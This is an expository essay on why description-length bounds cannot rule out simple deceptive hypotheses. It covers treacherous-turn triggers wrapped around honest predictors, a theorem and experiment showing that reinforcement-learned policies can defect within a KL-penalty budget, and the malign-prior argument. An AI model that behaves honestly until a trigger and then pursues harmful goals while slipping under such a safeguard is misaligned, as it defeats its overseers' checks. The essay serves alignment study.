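# Why description-length lower bounds cannot rule out simple deceptive hypotheses

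## What would it mean to prove that deceptive programs are longer?

Among models that fit the data, machine learning methods commonly favour those with short descriptions. This preference helps prediction, and some people who work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, have hoped that it also helps safety. They worry about a deceptive model, which predicts correctly for as long as anyone checks and then predicts falsely when the error does damage. If every deceptive model needed a longer description than an honest one, a strong enough preference for short descriptions would exclude them all. A description-length lower bound would make this hope exact by proving that every deceptive model needs at least some stated number of bits.

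In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski (2021) recounts a conversation in which someone took such a bound for granted. They argued that a program with goals of its own must contain a model of the world, the goals, and some machinery for pursuing them, while an ordinary predictor needs only the model, so the program with goals must be more complex. Demski calls this claim "exactly wrong". That phrase is stronger than Demski's actual objection, which is that nobody knows how to show that programs with goals are longer, not that they are shorter. Demski sees this ignorance as the whole problem, because with a proof, people could take the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, which is roughly what they wanted to do anyway.

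Demski takes seriously the claim that deceptive programs are longer. One argument for it is that deception requires extra machinery. Another is that a program that deceives its trainers has to pick the right moment to stop, so it also seems to need a model of the training process. Demski's counterarguments include the possibility that a short piece of inserted code could make any hypothesis treacherous. These arguments are all guesses about what programs probably contain. A proof would need to define what counts as a program, how to measure its length, and which programs count as deceptive.

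### Programs as hypotheses

The standard setting is Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give an accessible account of it. Observations arrive as a string of zeros and ones, and a hypothesis is a program that prints such a string. The hypothesis fits the data x if its output begins with x. Whatever it prints after x is its prediction. (Some hypotheses give probabilities where these give definite bits, but the definite kind is enough to follow the argument.)

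Programs need something to run on. A universal machine is a computer that can run every program, including programs written for any other computer, provided that someone supplies a suitable translator as part of the input. There are infinitely many universal machines, and choosing one amounts to choosing a programming language. Fix one and call it U. The description length of a program is then the number of bits in it as written for U, and the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

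K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with two numbers of a thousand digits. One consists entirely of nines, and a one-line loop prints it. The other is random, and the shortest program that prints it contains the whole number. The random number is therefore far more complex, although both are equally long. The length of the loop is only an upper limit on the first number's complexity, K, because a still shorter program may exist.

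Solomonoff's theory turns program lengths into degrees of belief. Suppose U reads its program from coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of n bits is 2^−n, and the universal prior gives the program this weight before any data come in. Each extra bit halves the weight, so, as Rathmanner and Hutter note, a program k bits longer than the shortest contributes only 2^−k as much.

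To see how this affects safety in a toy case, suppose a learner has to forecast each day whether a river will flood, and has ten years of records. An honest program of 500 bits reproduces the records and goes on forecasting well. A deceptive program of 510 bits reproduces the same records but forecasts "no flood" on some later day when the river does flood. The prior weights are 2^−500 and 2^−510, so the odds are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the honest program. If these were the only hypotheses, the learner would give the deceptive one a probability of 1 in 1,025, or just under 0.1%.

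The ten years of records do not change those odds, because Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave the data, and both programs gave the records probability 1. Only the flood distinguishes them, and by then the false forecast has already caused harm. Until the forecasts differ, the learner's only protection is that the deceptive program is ten bits longer. A difference of one bit would give odds of 2 to 1, and a difference of twenty bits about a million to one. If the deceptive program were ten bits shorter, the learner would favour it by 1,024 to 1.

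### Honest and deceptive hypotheses

An honest predictor is a hypothesis that fits the data and keeps predicting as well as it can. A deceptive hypothesis fits the data so far but later gives harmful false predictions. Its trigger is the event or time at which it stops predicting honestly, such as the day of the flood in the toy case.

These definitions are behavioural. They depend only on what a program prints, so the word "deceptive" implies no motive. Demski similarly uses "treacherous turn" for something that need not involve intentional deception, and "malign hypothesis" for one with catastrophic output, whatever goes on inside it. The behavioural definition has three drawbacks. It refers to a future that the learner has not seen, so nobody can apply it without assuming something about what comes next. Somebody also has to specify which errors count as "harmful", because the strings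 themselves don't settle that. Finally, the definition leaves a large middle group of hypotheses, neither honest nor deceptive, that fit the data and later go wrong harmlessly.

The claim that Demski attacked rests on a structural definition instead. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained model that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its effects. Their example of a system that doesn't qualify is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search, because its designers did the searching.

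Neither definition contains the other. A program that is just a table of forecasts, one of them disastrously false, is deceptive in the behavioural sense but has no goals. A program that plans its computations to forecast floods as accurately as possible is an optimizer and may be honest. A lower bound for programs that fit the structural definition would not apply to the table. Such a bound looks easy to prove because the definition requires extra parts (a search procedure, an objective, perhaps a model of the trainers), which seem to need extra bits.

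Demski asks for definitions that do not miss dangerous cases in this way. In the prospectus, a formal definition is "tight" if it includes more than necessary, so that ruling out everything under it certainly rules out the danger. Demski finds "internal search" too vague to use in a proof. Among the proposed replacements, generalization accuracy (how well a model predicts data it was not trained on) is tight, because a strong enough guarantee of accuracy would exclude treacherous turns along with every other error. However, the usual guarantees limit only how often errors occur. A predictor that errs once in a million forecasts can still err on the one that matters, so Demski also suggests weighting errors by their importance. Two other candidates stay closer to the structural idea. One covers any program that does significant inference after deployment, and the other covers any program that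 explicitly represents goals. Demski leaves open whether either is tight.

Broadening the definition of a dangerous program can lower the bound, because the shortest program in the larger set will be either the same length or shorter. A narrow definition may therefore allow a provable bound but miss some of the danger, while a definition broad enough to cover the danger requires a bound on a much more varied collection of programs. The argument from extra machinery works, if at all, only for narrow definitions.

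### What a measure of agency would have to add

One could try to save the structural route by measuring goals precisely, and formal measures exist. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same system. A "device" description states directly which outputs follow which inputs. An "agent" description states a goal and assumes that the system acts more or less rationally to reach it. Each kind of description starts with a probability of one half, which is then updated on the observed behaviour using Bayes' rule. In the version built on the universal prior, a device description of n bits gets the weight 2^−n, so the measure depends directly on description length.

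When a program behaves competently, stating its goal can be a shorter way to describe it than listing its parts. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which picks go moves without any search. It can be described as a device, with a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, or more briefly as an agent whose goal is to win at go. They also note that, under the universal prior, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of an interpreter, a fixed program that takes any goal and works out the matching actions. The distinction between agents and devices is therefore sharp only up to that fixed number of bits. This undercuts the idea that a goal must always add length, though it does not compare a deceptive hypothesis with an honest one.

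MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) take another approach in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that doesn't use program length. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse can turn towards some cheese or away from it. The mouse scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if it always turns towards the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and zero if it turns at random.

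To help answer this question, a measure like this would need an accompanying theorem that any program that fits x and scores above some threshold is at least a certain number of bits long. Neither paper sets out to prove one. A deceptive hypothesis and an honest predictor can also have identical outputs up to the trigger, so any score computed from those outputs alone would be the same for both. To tell them apart, the score would have to depend on behaviour after the trigger, which nobody has observed, or on the program's internals.

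Some researchers doubt that goal-directedness is an objective fact that can be measured. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every system with outputs can be described as goal-directed. For example, a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. To separate meaningful goals from empty ones, an observer has to add a principle of selection, and they hold that the choice of principle is arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from behaviour or by probing a model's internal states. In one of their examples, every path leads into a black hole, so a mouse that wanders at random looks exactly like one that seeks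 the black hole.

That conclusion may be too strong, since a measure can be useful even if it is relative to a stated frame. But a theorem about program length would have to include the frame, and a critic could always ask about programs that are dangerous under a different one. The behavioural definition avoids this dispute because it doesn't require a theory of what it means to want something, though it does require a standard of harm, which is itself hard to write down.

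### The certificate

With the behavioural definition in place, the desired result takes one sentence. Given data x, a certificate for a gap of g bits is a proof or computation, open to anyone's checking, which establishes that every deceptive hypothesis that fits x is at least g bits longer than some honest predictor that fits x. In symbols, let D(x) be the length of the shortest deceptive hypothesis that fits x and H(x) the length of the shortest honest predictor. The complexity gap is D(x) − H(x), and the certificate has to establish

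D(x) − H(x) ≥ g.

In the flood example, if the two programs are the shortest of their kinds, D(x) is 510, H(x) is 500, and the gap is 10. The definitions also allow the gap to be zero or negative.

How large g has to be depends on the learner. A learner that picks the shortest hypothesis that fits needs a gap of only one bit. Solomonoff's learner averages the predictions of all hypotheses that fit, according to their weights. For that learner, a gap of ten bits limits the weight of each deceptive program but not their total weight, and 1,024 different deceptive programs of 510 bits together weigh as much as one honest program of 500. A single hypothesis can also gain weight from many programs. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that random code can easily hit on a hypothesis that has either one short encoding or a great many longer ones. A certificate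 about shortest programs covers only the first case.

A lower bound on K(x) is harder to certify than an upper bound. To prove that K(x) is at most 500, it is enough to run one 500-bit program and check that it outputs x, no matter how the program was found. Proving that K(x) is at least 500 requires excluding every program shorter than 500 bits. There are 2^500 − 1 strings shorter than 500 bits, about 3 × 10^150, which is too many to try one by one.

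The number of candidate programs is a smaller obstacle than their running time, since a clever argument might rule out whole families of programs at once. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and others run forever. A program that has printed nothing after a trillion steps may still print x later. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) describes a procedure that shows the asymmetry between upper and lower bounds. It runs every candidate program for n steps, records the length of the shortest one that has printed x by then, and repeats with a larger n. The recorded length never increases and eventually reaches K(x), but the procedure gives no sign when this has happened, so at every stage the recorded length is proven only as an upper bound.

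The gap has this problem twice, because it is the difference between two minima. Exhibiting a deceptive hypothesis of 510 bits shows that D(x) is at most 510, but it does not limit the gap, since H(x) might be far smaller than anyone suspects. Similarly, exhibiting an honest predictor of 500 bits shows that H(x) is at most 500 but does not constrain D(x). The certificate needs an upper bound on H(x) and a lower bound on D(x), and the lower bound is a claim about every shorter program.

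A test run cannot prove even the cap on H(x), because no finite run can show that a program will keep predicting well forever. A run can expose a deceptive hypothesis, but only if it lasts until the trigger. One way around this is to suppose, as Rathmanner and Hutter do at one point, that some computable process generates the observations. A program for that process then counts as honest by assumption.

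A proof could also establish a gap of at least g bits without determining D(x) or H(x), by giving a procedure that turns any deceptive hypothesis into an honest predictor at least g bits shorter. The procedure would have to work on every deceptive hypothesis, or at least on all the short ones, including those built on principles that nobody has thought of. Proving an upper bound on the gap requires less, because a procedure for turning honest predictors into deceptive ones has to work only on the shortest honest predictor.

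A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones, so a computer can check it. Shen describes a theory more abstractly, as an algorithm that runs forever and lists theorems.

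A theory is sound if all its theorems are true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which requires only that the theory never prove both a statement and its negation. Checking a proof line by line shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but the conclusion is guaranteed to be true only if the theory is sound. This matters for certificates because any statement that one theory cannot prove is a theorem of another theory that adopts it as an axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes. Someone could adopt "every deceptive hypothesis that fits x has at least 510 bits" as an axiom, and the resulting one-line proof would pass every mechanical check but give no reason to trust the learner. A useful certificate must therefore come from a theory that people have independent grounds to think sound, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic or set theory. For any such theory, a theorem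 of Gregory Chaitin limits how large a lower bound on K(x) it can prove.

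## How much longer is a deceptive copy of an honest predictor?

Chaitin's theorem restricts proofs of lower bounds, but we can prove an upper bound on the complexity gap just by giving a recipe that turns an honest predictor into a deceptive hypothesis. One such recipe adds a number of bits that does not grow with the size of the predictor. This conflicts with the natural picture of a deceptive program as an honest one with a lot of machinery added.

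### The case for a large gap

According to the argument from extra machinery, a deceptive program is longer than an honest predictor because it seems to need more than a model of the world. It also needs a goal, a method of planning, and enough knowledge of its own training to tell when the checks have ended. If these additions took 1,000 bits, the program would have 2^−1000 times the honest predictor's weight under the universal prior, which is too little to worry about.

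Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* also considers an argument from Occam's razor. The universal prior is supposed to capture good inductive reasoning, so the short hypotheses that fit the data should be good explanations of the world, and a program with a hidden agenda doesn't look like one. Demski answers that someone can trust a prior for prediction without trusting it for decisions, since an adversary might choose when the rare errors occur. Besides, a believer in Occam's razor should expect the truth to be among the shortest hypotheses that fit, but not necessarily the very shortest.

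Demski responds to the argument from machinery by pointing out that the honest predictor may already contain the parts a deceptive one needs. Suppose the river in the flood example runs through a dam, and the operators open its gates to protect a town downstream. A program that forecasts this river well has to describe what the operators want and how they plan. A deceptive variant could call the same planning code with a different goal. The added length is then the length of the shortest program that produces the extra parts given everything else in the predictor, which can be much shorter than those parts written out alone. A model that predicts text about the whole world also has to cover how people train and test models, because people write about that, so a deceptive variant could reuse this knowledge too.

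A commenter on the prospectus objected that a deceptive program would still have to maintain two goals at all times, its own and the one it pretends to have, and keep track of what everything means for both. Demski replied that any system doing complex tasks in a complex environment has that kind of overhead anyway, so the question is where it puts the complexity. Neither gave a number. The reply shows that the extra parts might add little length, but a heavily compressed program could also mix its model of the dam operators so thoroughly into its forecasts that it has no separate planner for a deceptive copy to call. Demski suggests looking for tasks that share no information with agency, where the argument from machinery might hold.

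The AI researcher Michael Cohen disagreed with Demski's pessimism in the same comments, saying that choosing the single most probable hypothesis probably solves the problem in theory. Three years later, Cohen was the lead author of a paper with a theorem built on Demski's other suggestion, that a short piece of inserted code might turn any hypothesis into a treacherous one.

### Wrapping a predictor

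To make the suggestion exact, take an honest predictor h, an event E that has not yet happened, and a rule P for making predictions. Let w be the program "follow h until E happens, then follow P". Its length satisfies

length(w) ≤ length(h) + K(E) + K(P) + c.

Here K(E) is the length of the shortest program that reads a history and decides whether E has happened, and K(P) is the length of the shortest program that carries out P. The constant c pays for the "if" statement that joins the pieces. It depends on the universal machine but not on h, E or P, provided that programs are self-delimiting, meaning that the machine can tell from the bits themselves where each program ends. (Otherwise w would need extra bits to mark the boundaries.)

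Since w and h agree until E happens, w fits the data whenever h does. It is a deceptive hypothesis if E happens later and P then gives harmful false predictions. If E never happens, w is just a longer honest predictor. w doesn't need to model the training process or detect when the checks have ended, because the trigger is written into its code.

Philosophers know this construction from Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle, which *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists among the problems for theories of induction. An object is grue if it is green until 2020 and blue after that. Every green emerald seen before 2020 fitted "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a precise version for Solomonoff's theory. It combines a program p that prints the true sequence with the shortest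 program for a number t, which has length K(t). The combined program prints the true sequence up to step t − 1 and then a wrong symbol. Its length is at most length(p) + K(t) + c, where c is a constant.

In the flood example, h has 500 bits and prints one symbol a day, for "flood" or "no flood". Let E be "floods on three days running", which has not happened in the ten years of records, and let P be "print 'no flood' for ever". Suppose that, on the chosen machine, E costs 12 bits, P costs 8 and the constant is 10. (These numbers are invented, and on a real machine they could be a good deal larger.) The wrapped program then has 530 bits, an overhead of 30. Its prior weight relative to h is

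2^−530 / 2^−500 = 2^−30 = 1/1,073,741,824,

or about one in a billion.

As in the earlier comparison with a 510-bit program, data from before the trigger cannot lower this ratio, because the two programs make the same forecasts until then. After a century without three floods in a row, the ratio is still 2^−30.

A learner that takes the shorter of these two programs will choose h, so the construction is compatible with Cohen's hope for the single most probable hypothesis. One chance in a billion also seems like a small risk for a learner that averages over hypotheses, but w is only one of a great many wrapped copies of h.

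### Adding up the triggers

If a thousand different events each take 12 bits to specify, then h has a thousand wrapped copies of 530 bits, and together they weigh about a millionth as much as h. The total also has an upper bound. In a self-delimiting language no program is the beginning of another, so the weights 2^−length of all programs add up to at most 1. The sum of 2^−K(E) over every possible trigger is therefore at most 1, so all the copies that use the same P together weigh at most 2^−18 as much as h, or one part in 262,144. Letting P vary as well raises the bound to 2^−10, or one part in 1,024. The actual total is lower, because some of the events have already happened and others never will, but it can still be thousands of times the weight of the single best copy.

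This total matters to a learner that averages over hypotheses, as Solomonoff's does. But the copies do not all trigger on the same day, so the total measures the chance of a false prediction at some point. The risk on any one day comes from the copies that trigger that day.

The weight on a given day depends on how simple the day is to describe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses an encoding in which an arbitrary number n takes about log n + 2 log log n bits plus a constant, with logarithms to base 2. For an unremarkable day number near a million, that is about 29 bits plus the constant. The number 1,000,000 has a much shorter description. Leike and Hutter prove that the programs that match the true sequence until step t and then depart from it have a total weight of 2^−K(t), up to a constant factor that depends on the length of p. They also prove that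 the programs that will go wrong later have a total weight of at least a constant times 2^−m(t), where m(t) is the complexity of the simplest number that is t or larger.

Some very large numbers have very short descriptions, such as ten to the power of ten to the power of ten, so m(t) grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The weight on future triggers therefore vanishes more slowly than any computable rate. Leike and Hutter study the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If Solomonoff's learner sees no exceptions, it becomes certain of this hypothesis in the limit, but at this extremely slow rate, because there is always some simple future date on which the next raven might be white.

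A trigger doesn't have to be a date. Ebtekar and Cohen measure the novelty of a moment by the length of the shortest computable criterion that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment. The shorter the criterion, the more weight the universal prior gives to hypotheses that change their behavior at that moment.

### What the weight can buy

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies wrapping to a common safeguard in training language models. Developers first train a model to imitate human text. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn a high reward, and penalise it for straying from the imitator. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which is the average evidence the actions would give an observer that the new policy, and not the imitator, is choosing them. If the imitator gives an action a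 probability of one in a billion, a policy that is certain to take it incurs a penalty of about 30 bits. Developers hope that the imitator gives catastrophic actions so little probability that any policy taking them would exceed a set limit on the penalty.

An agent can be close to an imitator without being close to the people the imitator copies. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator, trained on limited data, assigns a 0.5% probability to pressing it. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

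Theorem 1 shows how far this problem extends for an ideal imitator. The imitator is Solomonoff's mixture of all computable hypotheses, written ξ, after it has seen a history in which trusted people chose the first k actions. The agent then acts, receives observations, and tries to maximise a utility function U of the history up to some final step m. Let V* be the highest expected utility it could reach, according to ξ's own predictions of the observations. Let E be an event that happens for the first time at step t. Then for every target v below V*, there is a policy whose expected utility exceeds v and whose KL divergence from ξ, over all the steps from t to m and whatever observations arrive, is less than

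Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(history)) bits.

(The published statement divides this sum by log 2, but the proof supports the plain sum, counted in bits.)

If U only adds up rewards, K(U) is very small. K(E) is the number of bits needed to specify the trigger, as before. The constant d covers the code for a search through possible plans, for Bayes' rule and for a few "if" statements, and it does not depend on E, t or m. The last term is needed because no program can compute ξ exactly, only approximate it from below. The planner therefore keeps adding computation to its search until the value it has established passes a threshold, which must be written into the program. This threshold equals v times the probability that ξ gave to the history so far. Anyone applying the theorem can choose v to make this product a simple number, though Cohen and colleagues note that this may require a target further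 from V*.

For each program s in the mixture, honest or not, let s′ be the wrapped program that runs s until E happens and then runs the planner. It is at most Δ bits longer than s, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of s. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so updating on the data before E doesn't change this ratio. The updated weights of all the programs s add up to 1, so the wrapped programs together have a weight of at least 2^−Δ. After E, they all run the same planner, so the mixture gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the planner gives it. Taking the logarithm of this ratio shows that the KL divergence between the planner and the mixture is at most Δ bits.

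This bears on the argument from extra machinery. The wrapped programs contain an explicit objective and a search for ways to reach it, so after the trigger they meet even the structural definition of an optimizer. Yet they contain no world model beyond s. The planner uses the universal mixture as its world model, which is a short program to write down, although nobody could run it to completion. If running time is not counted, planning and world-modelling add only a constant number of bits.

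The theorem also changes what a weight of 2^−30 means for safety. If people only sampled actions from the imitator, the planner would take over after E about once in a billion times. Reinforcement learning optimises for reward, and it can make the planner's behaviour certain with 30 bits of divergence from the imitator. A policy can copy the imitator until E happens, which leaves all its allowed divergence for that moment. The bound does not depend on k, so more data from trusted people help only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that these events run out extremely slowly.

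Such a policy is dangerous only if training finds it, and the theorem proves only that it exists within the budget. The policy is also harmful only if very high utility, as the designers wrote it down, is a bad outcome. Cohen and colleagues assume this based on earlier work on imperfect reward functions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome can depend heavily on the reward's errors. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that huge errors are extremely rare, the best policies under a loose enough KL penalty become arbitrarily good, but if they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future ones may not be.

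### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, then close to the state of the art among purely predictive models. The model wrote a conversation between a teacher and a student. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the teacher's side. A separate classifier scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. The unadjusted model played the student and also served as the imitator. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The design of the network capped the total KL divergence for a conversation at 10 or 20 nats, which is about 14 or 29 bits. The team trained four agents under the smaller cap and three under the larger, and discarded one of the four because it had learned poorly.

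The agents learned to send empty replies. When the teacher sent one, the student tended to do the same, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, an agent could establish this pattern firmly, and it also switched from double to single spacing to fit more exchanges into the conversation. With 10 nats, it succeeded only some of the time. In both cases, the agents used most of the budget on the first few replies. After that, the base model was likely to continue the pattern, so further empty replies used almost none of the budget. When the team doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total budget fixed, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

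GPT-3.5-turbo was shown pairs of transcripts and asked which teacher was better. It chose the base model over the 20-nat agents in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agents in 84.7%, and it chose the 10-nat agents over the 20-nat agents in 82.3%. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a hesitant student with silence, so they infer that the agent's behavior differs more from that of real people than from that of the base model that imitates them.

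This is good evidence that an agent can switch lastingly to simple behaviour while incurring only one small penalty. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. No new event triggered the silence, Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian mixture, and Cohen and colleagues themselves say that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being optimal.

Later experiments with KL penalties have had mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with an automatic judge, then assessed the results with a stronger one. It found similar reward hacking (high scores without the intended quality) at penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that in the small model Pythia 1B, a stronger penalty keeps the policy close to its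 starting point but reduces exploration. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a setting in which training without the penalty suppressed reward hacking. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the model back towards the base model's mix of genuine and hacked answers. These experiments test the safeguard in general and don't measure the penalty for adding a trigger, which is the quantity in the theorem.

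### A limit in one direction

Wrapping proves something definite about the complexity gap. Let h be the shortest honest predictor that fits x, so that its length is H(x). If E will happen and P is harmful afterwards, then w is a deceptive hypothesis, and the shortest deceptive hypothesis can be no longer than w:

D(x) − H(x) ≤ K(E) + K(P) + c.

In the flood example, the gap is at most 30 bits, so no sound theory can prove a gap of 31 bits. This follows without knowing h, because the overhead is the same for every predictor. A simpler trigger or a simpler harmful rule lowers the limit. The rule "print the opposite of what h prints" might add only a few bits, because h is already in the program.

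The inequality puts no floor under D(x), because a deceptive hypothesis need not contain an honest predictor at all. One step in Leike and Hutter's proof does give a lower bound of a kind. Let q be any program that first departs from h at step t. By running q and h side by side and counting the symbols until they differ, one recovers t. The two programs together therefore describe t, so

length(q) ≥ K(t) − length(h) − c′,

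where c′ is another constant. With a predictor of 500 bits and a day that takes 29 bits to specify, this says that q is at least −471 − c′ bits long, which is true of every program. The bound begins to exclude anything only when the date of the false turn takes more bits to describe than the whole honest predictor. For triggers simpler than that, a wrapped copy of 530 bits is compatible with an unrelated deceptive program of 490 bits that fits the same ten years of records.

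## Could the shortest hypothesis that fits the data be deceptive?

The shortest hypothesis that fits the data can be deceptive when data are scarce. Suppose the river records covered a single dry year. The program "print 'no flood' for ever" fits them and is very short, whereas a program that predicts later floods needs code for rain and dams. Only finitely many programs are this short or shorter, so for all but finitely many of the possible futures that contain a flood, every program that predicts that future correctly is longer. More data fix this particular problem, because the first recorded flood rules out the "no flood" program.

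It is much less clear whether a short deceptive hypothesis could fit the data for decades and then fail at a moment that matters. Wrapping doesn't settle this, since a wrapped program is longer than the predictor inside it. To be shorter than every honest predictor, a deceptive program would have to generate the same data in a different way. In a 2016 blog post, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a way this might happen, in which the inhabitants of a simulated universe produce the false predictions. At least two people who initially doubted the idea were later partly persuaded.

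### The malign prior argument

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument in detail, starting with a joke programming language called python^10. It is the same as Python, except that the programmer has to type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write almost any program in python^10 is therefore to type "exec" with each letter repeated ten times and put normal Python in the quotation marks. If python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass it.

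Suppose a learner has to predict what a certain person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and outputs what the person types. The second program may well be shorter, because the universe may have begun in a much simpler state than any room is in now. The universal prior does not penalize its longer running time. But the program also has to specify where in the universe to look, which could take a great many bits. A detour like exec might save some of those bits. The program could run a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and write down what the person types.

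The inhabitants would need a reason to do so. In a universe with simple laws that runs for long enough, evolution may produce reasoners with preferences, who spread and take control of much of their surroundings. They work out their own physics, see that it is simple, and infer that programs for their universe have high weight in the universal prior. If a learner in another universe uses that prior to make important decisions, the reasoners can influence those decisions through what they write in places that are easy to specify. They simulate other universes until they find such a learner, and copy its data, symbol by symbol, into one of these places. When the learner comes to a decision they care about, they write a false continuation of the data.

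The program "run this universe and read that place" then fits the data, and it is deceptive in the behavioural sense. Its code contains only some laws, a starting state and a rule for reading. The goal, the trigger and the model of the learner arise only as the program runs. Xu uses this to answer the objection that a predictor which turns malign after a million correct symbols must be longer than one that never does. The objection is right about a wrapped predictor, because deleting its "if" statement and harmful rule leaves a shorter honest predictor. The universe program has no such parts to delete, so it doesn't automatically come with a shorter honest version.

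### Counting the bits

The honest rival is physics plus a pointer to the observer, say a camera whose pictures the learner has to predict. Write K(a | b) for the length of the shortest program that produces a when it already has b. Leaving aside small constants, the honest program has a length of about

K(our laws) + K(our starting state | our laws) + K(camera | our universe),

and the deceptive one has a length of about

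K(their laws) + K(their starting state | their laws) + K(place to read | their universe) + s.

The last term, s, is the number of bits needed to specify this learner's data rather than another's. The reasoners may copy many learners, and some civilisations will copy none. If they wrote the data of a thousand learners in a thousand equally simple places, s would be about ten bits. Each sum is only an upper bound, since a shorter program of either kind might exist.

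Xu tries to estimate the length of a deceptive hypothesis using Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Hobbyists have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language, and one of them told Xu that the 6-byte program contains closer to 4 bytes of information. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 bytes for a rule such as "read this cell at regular intervals". The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu thinks anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes is reasonable.

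Only the size of the Game of Life is based on existing programs. An eight-by-eight square has 2^64 possible patterns, but nobody has shown that any of them leads to intelligent life, and Xu calls this part of the estimate a non-expert's guess. Xu then compares the 16 bytes with the learner's data, which would have to include at least a megabyte of information about the decision and the version of the prior in use. But a megabyte of observations can have a far shorter description, just as a thousand nines do, and the honest predictor must account for the same megabyte. The relevant quantity is therefore the difference between the total description lengths of the deceptive and honest hypotheses.

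Most of the honest program's length is probably in the pointer. Charlie Steiner, a contributor listed in the index *Malign Prior Arguments*, guessed in 2022 that the laws of our universe take perhaps a few hundred bits and the design of a simple computer under a few thousand. The pointer that picks out one such computer from the others in the universe probably takes many more. The deceptive program can leave out part of this pointer because the reasoners look only for learners worth influencing. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the reasoners, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the rest would save 30 to 40 bits.

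| Part of the description | Honest predictor | Deceptive hypothesis | Basis for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Ours | A simpler universe's | 48 to 768 bits for existing Game of Life programs; ours are a guess |
| Starting state | Ours | One that leads to reasoners | A guess of 64 bits for the Game of Life, which nobody can check |
| Where to read | The camera | A place the reasoners control | A guess of 16 bits for the place; no reliable figure for the camera |
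| Which learner (s) | Part of the camera's address | The share of the reasoners' writing that copies this learner | None |

Every row includes a quantity that nobody knows how to calculate, and a ten-bit error in it changes the odds between the two programs by a factor of about a thousand.

### Whether the reasoners could do it

Michael Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the reasoners could never find the right place to write. The machine running their universe puts its output on a tape that nothing inside the universe can read, so they have no evidence about which events reach the tape. Cohen imagined a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could be any of three commands. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which intelligence can't reduce without evidence.

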